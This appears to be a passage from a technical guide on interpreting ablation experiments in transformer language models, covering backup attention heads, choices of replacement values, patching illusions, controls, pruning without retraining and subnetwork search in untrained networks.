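Suppose an invented network has a margin of 3.0, which falls to 2.6 when the primary set is removed. Five candidates might give these results:

| Candidate | Margin without it | Change from 3.0 | Margin without it or the primary set | Change from 2.6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.95 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.00 | +0.95 |
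| Parallel route | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Supplies the primary set | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Opposes the answer | 3.50 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Irrelevant | 3.00 | 0 | 2.60 | 0 | 0 |

The backup looks almost irrelevant if it is ablated only in the intact network, and looks the same as the parallel route if it is ablated only after the removal. The difference between the two measurements identifies the backup. This difference also equals the extra damage from ablating the primary set and the backup together. Removing the primary set causes damage of 0.40 and removing the backup causes 0.05, but removing both causes 1.40, which is 0.95 more than the sum.

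In practice, Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change using the logits of all tokens rather than the margin. They take the change in each token's logit, subtract the average change, square the result, and average again, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it. They subtract the average because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The evaluator needs to know which components to put in the primary set, but not the right answer. Scoring all 141 heads takes 283 ablations, two per head plus one of the primary set, which a single graphics processor can finish in seconds.

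### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be found by measuring components one at a time in the intact network. The proof constructs a small network with this output:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a push towards the answer, and q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1, and 0 if the backup is ablated. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula, so it can't affect the output.

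While the primary set is present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup or slightly changing its activation therefore has no effect, and the same is true of n. The two components have the same activation, gradient (the effect of a small change in activation) and ablation effect, so any score calculated from these measurements must be the same for both.

Once the primary set is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Because b is 1, the backup supplies the whole push and the output stays the same. But ablating the backup now removes w completely, while ablating n still has no effect.

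The proof shows that such a network is possible, but not that real backups are this hard to detect. It also doesn't cover every measurement of an intact network, so a researcher could still notice that a head attends to the right name, or that its activity rises and falls with that of the name movers.

### How well the method finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested their ranking against the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

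| Basis for ranking the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Separate ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

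The last two rows show that the intact model contains strong clues to which heads are its backups. But attention to the right name is a useful clue only to someone who already knows how the task works. The ranking is also less useful in practice than an AUC of 0.941 suggests, because there are so few backups. Only four of the top eight heads were backups.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so a method that also removes them might have an unfair advantage when tested against their list. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but normally contribute little. Three of the five were also on the original list. On the new list, conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for separate ablation.

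Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing any important heads would produce the same ranking. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore depends on which heads are removed, and an evaluator who chooses the wrong primary set will not find these backups. The set need not be complete, though, since removing a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94.

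To check that the backups sustain the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the eight heads ranked highest by the best gradient-based estimate lowered it by 1.36, and none of them was a known backup. A large fall after freezing shows that the heads matter to the remaining behaviour, but it is weak evidence that they are the backups an evaluator is looking for.

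A stricter test compares the effect of removing the selected heads with the effect of removing the known backups. With the name movers also removed in both cases, the resulting margins differed by an average of 0.99 per sentence when conditional co-ablation selected the heads, and by 1.24 when they were selected at random. The improvement over random selection is statistically reliable but modest. The method finds many of the right heads, but its top eight are not a substitute for the known list.

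Outside GPT-2 Small, nobody has a list of backups to check against. Gong and colleagues instead used induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they predict "B". In eight models of up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by their method. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, from about twice to 22 times as much. But in three of the eight, choosing the heads with the largest separate effects did more damage than using the method. These results suggest that the method finds important heads in other models, but they do not establish that the heads are backups.

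### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues regard compensation as the release of an existing opposition. They argue that later components respond to the ablated one by the same rule before and after the ablation. Comparing the network only with and without the ablated component cannot reveal this rule, because two measurements can't distinguish a later component that switches on from one that responds gradually.

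Their main experiments test how four models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. They call the one or two neurons central to each model's judgement the core. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin between "true" and "false" answers.

The researchers could also move the core part of the way. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement the model is reading, and m the midpoint between its activations on the two statements of the pair. The researchers set the neuron to:

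activation = m + dose × (a − m)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 5. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 8, as in the intact model, and a dose of +½ puts it at 6.5. A dose of 0 puts it at 5, where it no longer distinguishes the statements, and a dose of −1 puts it at 2, as if the statement were false.

Ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose its size. A researcher who assumes that setting this neuron to zero turns it "off" would misread the results on both statements. On the true statement, zero gives a dose of (0 − 5) / (8 − 5), or about −1.7, which more than reverses the neuron's usual signal. On the false statement, it gives (0 − 5) / (2 − 5), or about +1.7, which strengthens that signal.

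### A straight-line response

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components supported the right answer at each dose. They ran the dosed model on a statement, and ran it again with one later component set to the value it takes on the opposite statement, under the corresponding dose. The resulting fall in the margin is that component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Their proposed law is:

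E = own + gamma × dose

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and gamma is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if gamma is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if gamma is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

The researchers tested 81 directions, each a fixed pattern that a neuron or attention head adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Of these, 68 had a gamma reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They had selected directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio is not an estimate for the whole network.

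To test the straight line, they fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate "own" values for true and false statements. Then they ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in these new measurements (out-of-sample R²), depending on the model. A typical prediction was off by about 9% of the direction's full range.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear. The new doses lay between doses already measured, where almost any smooth curve would predict the responses well. A slightly bent curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer held.

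The weights also provide some evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. Gamma tended to be larger when the pattern the core writes more closely matched the pattern a later component reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicted the component's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it does not isolate gamma.

### What the slope leaves out

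A negative gamma does not show that a component opposed the answer in the intact model. Two neurons that Ahmad and colleagues measured in Mistral 7B make this clear. The contributions below follow from their fitted values:

| Neuron | Own | Gamma | E at dose +1 (intact) | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |

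Neurons 8773 and 4907 both count as counterweights by the paper's definition. Neuron 8773 strongly opposes the right answer in the intact model and stops doing so as the core's signal reverses. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right answer afterwards, so most researchers would call it a backup. An evaluator needs both the slope and the intact contribution (own + gamma) to tell them apart.

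A dormant backup can follow the law exactly. In the network from Gong and colleagues' proof, suppose the primary set fades gradually, so that q falls from 1 to 0. The backup's contribution is (1 − q) × w, which rises linearly from zero. A linear rise is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but not against a backup that contributed nothing in the intact network.

Conditional co-ablation has the opposite weakness. It looks for components whose effects grow, but an opposing component's effect shrinks as it stops opposing. In the invented table, the component that opposed the answer made up for 0.40 of the lost margin, yet it had the lowest growth score of the five. The method should therefore rank neuron 4907 high and neuron 8773 low, although neuron 8773's contribution changed about four times as much. An evaluator who uses the method to list every component that sustains a behaviour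 will miss those that help by no longer opposing it.

### Both kinds of compensation in one model

Measurements of GPT-2 Small suggest that both processes occur in that model. According to Gong and colleagues, the eight backups together contributed 0.57 directly to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The backups therefore gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16. The other heads include the two that lower the right name's score, but they may also include unlisted backups, so the 1.16 may not all come from reduced opposition.

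Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same circuit by changing the signal in heads 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and can respond to the change. Seven of them followed the law, all with a negative gamma. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next largest. Five of the others were backups. The seventh was head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues count as a name mover rather than a backup, so a head can belong to the primary set and still respond to the loss of the others.

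The two studies report different results for head 10.6, but they tested it differently. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and found that the head's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, which they present as a clear example of a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues left one name mover, head 10.0, in place, changed the signal in the other two instead of removing them, and measured 10.6's total effect. They found a response too small to distinguish from zero. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, and finding out which would require an experiment that varied them one at a time.

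### A switch or a gradual response

Measuring a backup's effect at intermediate strengths of removal can help show whether it switches on at a threshold or responds in proportion to the damage. Suppose its effect is 0.05 before a full removal and 0.10 after it. If the backup switches on at a threshold, its effect should stay at 0.05 and then jump. If it responds in proportion, its effect should be about 0.075 when half the signal is gone.

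Gong and colleagues ran a version of this test. They turned the name movers down in steps and, at each step, measured how much the margin fell when they ablated a backup. The table compares the average for the eight backups with two invented patterns that have the same endpoints:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Measured effect of a backup | Straight line | Switch after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
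| 0% | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The measured values lie almost exactly on the straight line and start above zero. On average, the best-known backup heads already helped the right answer in the intact model, and they helped it more as the name movers weakened. This supports Ahmad and colleagues on the shape of the response, but it doesn't support a broader claim that all compensation is released opposition, because these heads were helping from the start.

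Whether such heads are "recruited" is partly a matter of definition. Because no training followed the ablation, the rule by which they respond must already have been in the weights, but much of their contribution appears only after the removal. For an evaluator, the useful distinctions are whether a component opposed the answer, did nothing or already supported it in the intact network, and how its contribution changes as the damage increases.

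Neither study rules out a component that does nothing until the damage reaches a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence comes from one kind of true-or-false judgement and ten heads in GPT-2 Small. Gong and colleagues have known backups for only one task, and their main experiments cover only attention heads. Both also report averages over many prompts, which can hide a threshold. If a backup switched on at 30% damage for some prompts and at 70% for others, its average effect would still rise gradually. An evaluator who suspects a threshold should plot each prompt's response against the amount of damage before averaging.

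## Choosing the ablation and its controls

A researcher who ablates a head or an MLP layer in a transformer must replace its output with some value, which later layers then process like any other. The replacement can therefore cause damage beyond the loss of the component, or preserve a behaviour through a route the intact network never uses.

### What the replacement removes and adds

Researchers mostly choose among five replacements:

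| Ablation | What goes in | What is lost | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The component's usual output level and its response to the input | A sum without a constant they may rely on |
| Mean | The average output over a set of texts | The response to the input | The usual level, but perhaps a value that no single text produces |
| Resample | The output on another text, chosen at random | The response to this input | A natural output that may contradict the rest of the stream |
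| Counterfactual | The output on the same text with one crucial detail changed | That detail | A natural output that mostly agrees with the rest |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | The response to the input | The constant they cope with best |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input, and spoofing inserts misleading information. Suppose a head's output points to "Mary", and a researcher replaces it with the head's output from a text about Tom. Later layers lose the signal for Mary and also receive one for Tom. The drop in score combines both harms, although only the first reflects what the head contributed.

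Optimal ablation aims to minimise spoofing. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inserted constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean, to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. If L(a) is the average loss with the constant a inserted, then zero ablation gives L(0), mean ablation gives L(mean), and resample ablation gives the average of L(a) over many values of a. None of these can be lower than the minimum of L, which optimal ablation tries to find.

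On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the three older methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage those methods measure on this task comes from the inserted value.

Optimal ablation can make a lost ability seem to have survived, because the researcher chooses the constant to preserve the output, so the constant can supply part of the answer. If nine in ten test sentences need "is", a constant that favours "is" can keep accuracy near 90% even if the model no longer uses grammar. Using equal numbers of "is" and "are" sentences avoids this particular problem.

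### A constant that looks like an ability

Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" by a single score, the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Component C adds 5.1 to the score when the subject is singular and 4.9 when it is plural. The rest of the network adds −3.0 for singular subjects and −7.0 for plural ones.

| Replacement for C | Score, singular subject | Score, plural subject | Accuracy |
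|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | +2.1 | −2.1 | 100% |
| Zero | −3.0 | −7.0 | 50% |
| Mean (5.0) | +2.0 | −2.0 | 100% |
| Resample (5.1 or 4.9) | +2.1 or +1.9 | −1.9 or −2.1 | 100% |

C looks vital under zero ablation, because the network then answers "are" every time, but unimportant under mean ablation, because the score moves by only 0.1. Both measurements are correct, since C carries almost no information about the subject but the rest of the network learned to work with its constant contribution of about 5. An engineer who wants to prune C needs the zero-ablation result, because pruning also removes the constant, unless the engineer adds 5.0 back as a fixed bias. A researcher looking for where the network works out the verb should give more weight to the mean-ablation result.

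Sometimes it matters little whether ablated units are set to zero or to an average. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical rules, in seven models. With either replacement, this did more damage than ablating random units.

The two methods also gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Replacing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that both methods ranked the first MLP layer as most important for GPT-2 Small's recall of facts, although the measured effects differed in size.

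Mean ablation can also be too gentle to tell components apart. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, mean-ablating either of two groups of heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished them. The researchers used zero ablation as a deliberately harsher test, and claimed only that the results showed what happens when the heads are completely off.

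Zero ablation isn't always the harsher choice, because normalisation can strongly compensate for the missing output. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to that logit.

The difference between ablation methods is greater when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else, to test whether those few are enough. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when researchers removed the components they had found. When they kept only those components, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. Zero ablation preserves more predictions because it also removes the components that lower the answer's logit, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact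 model. If a behaviour remains after an evaluator zeroes most of a network, the main reason may be that the components suppressing it were removed.

### Values the network never produces

A network learns to handle the activations that occur during training, and its response to other activations may be arbitrary. Mean ablation can easily insert a value that never occurs. For example, if a neuron's activation is +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 0. Resampling inserts an output that does occur, but perhaps never in combination with the values in the rest of the residual stream.

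Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a circle to show how mixing natural activations can produce one outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers prove that mixing activations in this way eventually leaves the natural range for nearly every shape, and they measured such departures in three common intervention methods.

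Many claims still hold if a departure from natural activations has no effect on later layers. But a departure can also activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, a layer outputs four numbers, a, b, c and d. A later unit outputs a + b − c − d if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero on all the natural inputs in the example. The network assigns an input to class A if any of its later units is active, and to class B otherwise.

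The researchers try to turn a class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A by adding the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the network answers A. For this input, the answer comes entirely from this unit, which class A inputs never activate, so the result does not confirm that the network uses the average difference to recognise class A, even though it seems to.

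Ablation replaces activations with other values, and those values could accidentally activate a pathway that preserves the behaviour. An evaluator could mistake this pathway for a backup. Trying several replacement values helps to distinguish the two. A genuine backup responds to the loss of a signal, so it should respond to most values that remove the signal, whereas an accidental pathway may depend on one particular value.

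### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers often replace a component's output only along one direction, which they suspect carries a particular piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this replacement can create the mechanism that researchers seem to have found.

Their toy network copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, the second is dormant, and the third does the copying. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the hidden units' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the researcher had changed the stored input, although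 the third unit still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have the desired effect on the output. In an MLP layer, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode which name came first. Substituting its value from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's margin by 46.7%. But replacing the whole layer's activity in the same way raised the margin by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed this test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

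Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that removing the disconnected part also makes the toy network's third unit fail the test, even though that unit does the copying. Patching only that unit with its value from an input of 5 gives the correct output of 5. But some combinations of the second and third units cancel at the output, and removing that part of the direction reduces the output to 1.8.

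Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They argue that a relative fall in the margin can be misleading, because a model that lowers its probability for a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 loses about half its margin without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

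Both groups accept that this MLP layer carries little information about the order of the names. They disagree about whether the 46.7% is a misleading success or no success at all. Replacing the whole layer did not reduce the margin or change any answers. This is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the disputed test or the choice of measure.

### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers can't be certain which mechanism produced an answer in an ordinary model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted extra pathways in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could disable them to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

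Measuring how far an inserted activation is from natural ones did not identify these cases. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two such measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Inserted activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism.

Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If most of the margin disappeared, the answer had depended on abnormal activity. This test had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUCs in the three larger models fell to between 0.39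 and 0.70.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions. With the single strongest component barred, 49 of the 154 successes on verb agreement showed signs of a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen also applied the test to the models with planted pathways, where it detected 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against out-of-range pathways on these tasks, but almost no evidence against pathways that use unusual combinations.

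### What each control rules out

Removing a large enough part of a network damages almost any behaviour. Researchers can control for this by removing random components that match the chosen ones in number, type and depth. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that ablating the units for a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units.

Comparison with random removals can't show that a component is specific to a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points (5.4 with a second method of finding circuits). The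 circuits had many MLP layers in common, so much of what they identified was components that many tasks use. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks.

If the researcher wants to study how the network responds, the control removals should also do about as much damage as the chosen ones. Gong and colleagues did this with their matched sets of heads. Otherwise, the response may only reflect how badly the removal disrupted the network.

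To support a claim that a behaviour survived, the evaluator also needs to ablate a component that is clearly essential to it. If this also leaves the score unchanged, the test may be too easy or the ablation too weak to show anything. Liu and Chen's planted pathways serve a similar purpose by showing which failures the test can detect.

Repeating the ablation with other replacement values tests whether the effect depends on one particular value. Zero, mean and resample ablation are a reasonable minimum, and Ahmad and colleagues' graded doses can show where between them the behaviour changes.

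Researchers should measure both accuracy and a graded outcome such as the logit difference. Accuracy can miss a large loss that doesn't quite change the answer, and a ratio of logit differences can make a trivial loss look large. They should also report results for each prompt, because an ablation that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

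Repeating the experiment with different random seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K performance by 5.99% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.82, so one random removal would have been a poor control. Hardware can also affect results. Some AUCs changed by up to 0.21 when Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same seed on a different graphics processor.

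New test sentences guard against overfitting, but they reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. For example, the rule of matching the verb to the nearest noun wrongly gives a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet".

### What to ask of a published result

- **What exactly replaced the output?** For mean and resample ablation, the answer should include the texts that supplied the values. An average over sentences that all need "is" may still favour "is".
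- **Is the claim about information or about necessity?** Zero ablation can show that a network needs a component's output, but not that the component works out the answer.
- **Did the intact network do the task well?** Li and Subramani found ablation results hard to interpret for much of the training of OLMo-2-1B, because the model's accuracy was near chance before they removed anything.
- **Did the researchers choose and test the components on different examples?** Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find each circuit and another 200 to measure the damage.
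- **Would another search have found the same components?** Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that had only 23% of their combined components in common. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common.
- **How much do the models differ?** The average fall of 7.61% that Kryvosheieva and colleagues report ranges from 0.76% in a DeepSeek model to 20.91% in a Gemma model.
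- **Which result would have counted against the claim?** If the authors would have read survival as proof of a backup and failure as proof of importance, the experiment could not have shown that the component was irrelevant.

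## Checking a pruned network before any retraining

Pruning tends to damage a network, so engineers usually retrain it soon afterward. An evaluator should test the network before retraining, while everything it can do still comes from weights it already had, and save a copy, because retraining overwrites those weights.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, or the heads and neurons whose weights are smallest overall. Random pruning ignores the weights' values and mostly serves as a comparison. Neither method uses the correct answers to a task, so neither can fit the network to it. Some other methods do, which makes a good score much harder to interpret, because the pruning itself may have fitted the network to the task.

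### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 Small in twelve ways and tested each version on the Mary and John task without retraining. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random. They also measured perplexity on short stories. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

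| Removed | Accuracy | Average margin | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | +2.94 | 11.5 |
| Smallest 30% of heads | 51.4% | +0.20 | 23.4 |
| Smallest 50% of heads | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |
| Random 30% of heads | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| Smallest 30% of neurons | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| Smallest 70% of neurons | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |

The model chooses between two names, so guessing would score about 50%. None of the twelve versions did noticeably better, and the best scored 51.4%. All twelve lost the ability to do this task, but the study shows two different ways of losing it.

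Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the first "zeroing". When they removed the smallest half of the heads, the name movers, their backups and the heads that oppose them all contributed nothing, because their weights were gone. They attribute the remaining 45.7% accuracy to other parts of the network, which they say happen to favour the right name on most sentences. But the accuracy is below half and the average margin is negative, so the model favoured the wrong name slightly more often. On 300 sentences, 45.7% is compatible with guessing, so it doesn't show that the model kept nearly half of its original ability.

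The second is inversion. Removing the smallest 30% of neurons left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but the name movers' combined contribution to the margin fell from +3.58 to −1.10. They were attending to the wrong name, with head 9.6 giving 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary". The opposing heads also reversed and pushed slightly towards "Mary", presumably because they too were attending to "John".

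By perplexity, this model looks less damaged than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random (74.6 against 140.1), although its margin is much worse. An evaluator who only checked that the circuit's heads were still there would also have passed it. The paper adds that accuracy obscures this kind of failure, which seems wrong, because a score of 17.7% on a choice between two names is far too low to come from guessing. The model can still tell the names apart, but that may not require much of the original mechanism, since a model that repeated the most recent name would be wrong just as reliably.

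Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that magnitude pruning removed the largest neurons, which supply the information about names and positions that the heads need. This does not fit their description of the method, which removes the neurons with the lowest scores. The more general idea, that the name movers survived but received damaged input, has better support. Removing 30% of the heads at random damaged earlier heads that feed the name movers and also reversed the name movers' contribution, though less strongly.

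The results come from one small model and one random seed, so each randomly pruned version is a single random sample. The two pruning methods also differ in more than how they rank units, because magnitude pruning removed the smallest units from anywhere in the model, while random pruning removed the same share from every layer.

Pruning affected a second task differently. The model had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, which GPT-2 Small does mostly with its MLP layers. The intact model scored 94.0%. Without the smallest 30% of heads it still scored 66.1%, but without the smallest 30% of neurons it scored 0.2%. An evaluator who finds that a pruned network has kept one ability therefore can't assume it has kept another.

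### When choosing weights is a form of training

A mask specifies which of a network's weights to keep and which to set to zero. Researchers can choose a mask by a fixed rule, such as weight magnitude, or search for one that makes the remaining subnetwork good at a task. They often use such searches to find circuits. Even if the subnetwork does the task and the remaining weights are unchanged, the original network may not have contained the mechanism.

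Experiments on untrained networks show why this doesn't follow. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to networks with random weights. Without a mask, these networks classify images no better than chance (10% with ten classes). The table gives the best accuracies with a mask for a small network that reads handwritten digits and a larger one that classifies small photographs.

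| Network | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask based on how a copy's weights changed in training | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Random weights, learned mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Random weights, learned mask, kept weights scaled up | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained weights, no mask | 97.7% | 78.3% |

The first mask kept weights that were large in the trained copy and had the same sign as before training. For the learned masks, Zhou and colleagues used gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but adjusted the mask instead of the weights. The digit network's mask contains one decision for each of about 266,000 weights, which is plenty of room to store information learned from the training images. They conclude that masking is itself a kind of training.

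Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs. Their method gives every weight a score and keeps a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores. After each batch of images, it updates the scores:

new score = old score − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

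Here w is the fixed weight, Z is the output of the neuron it comes from, I is the total input to the neuron it leads to, L is the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), and α is the step size. The score rises if the weight pushes the receiving neuron in the direction that reduces the loss. Ordinary training would change the weight itself by −α × (∂L/∂I) × Z, so the search uses the same training signal, multiplied by the fixed weight.

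The method kept 20.6 million of the 69 million random weights in a large image classifier, and the subnetwork scored 73.3%. A smaller classifier with 21.8 million trained weights scored the same. The large network's outputs were meaningless with all its random weights in place, so the subnetwork's ability came from selecting which weights to keep.

Such subnetworks exist because a network contains so many possible subnetworks. For example, there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100. If each of S subnetworks independently had a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that none was good enough would be (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. Consistent with this, Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible subnetworks is largest.

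Language models have the same problem. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built the layers of a translation model by applying several masks to a single layer of random weights. With word vectors taken from a trained model, the translation model scored 98% as high as a small trained transformer on one test and 92% as high as a larger one on another.

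### The untrained-network control

An evaluator can find out how much of a result comes from the search by running the same search, with the same data and settings, on an untrained network of the same design. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) did this with BERT. They searched for subnetworks that could perform three language tasks, and trained a small output layer for each. They then repeated the search after resetting BERT's layers to random weights, and again after also resetting its word vectors.

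| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Layers and word vectors reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding the grammatical links between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

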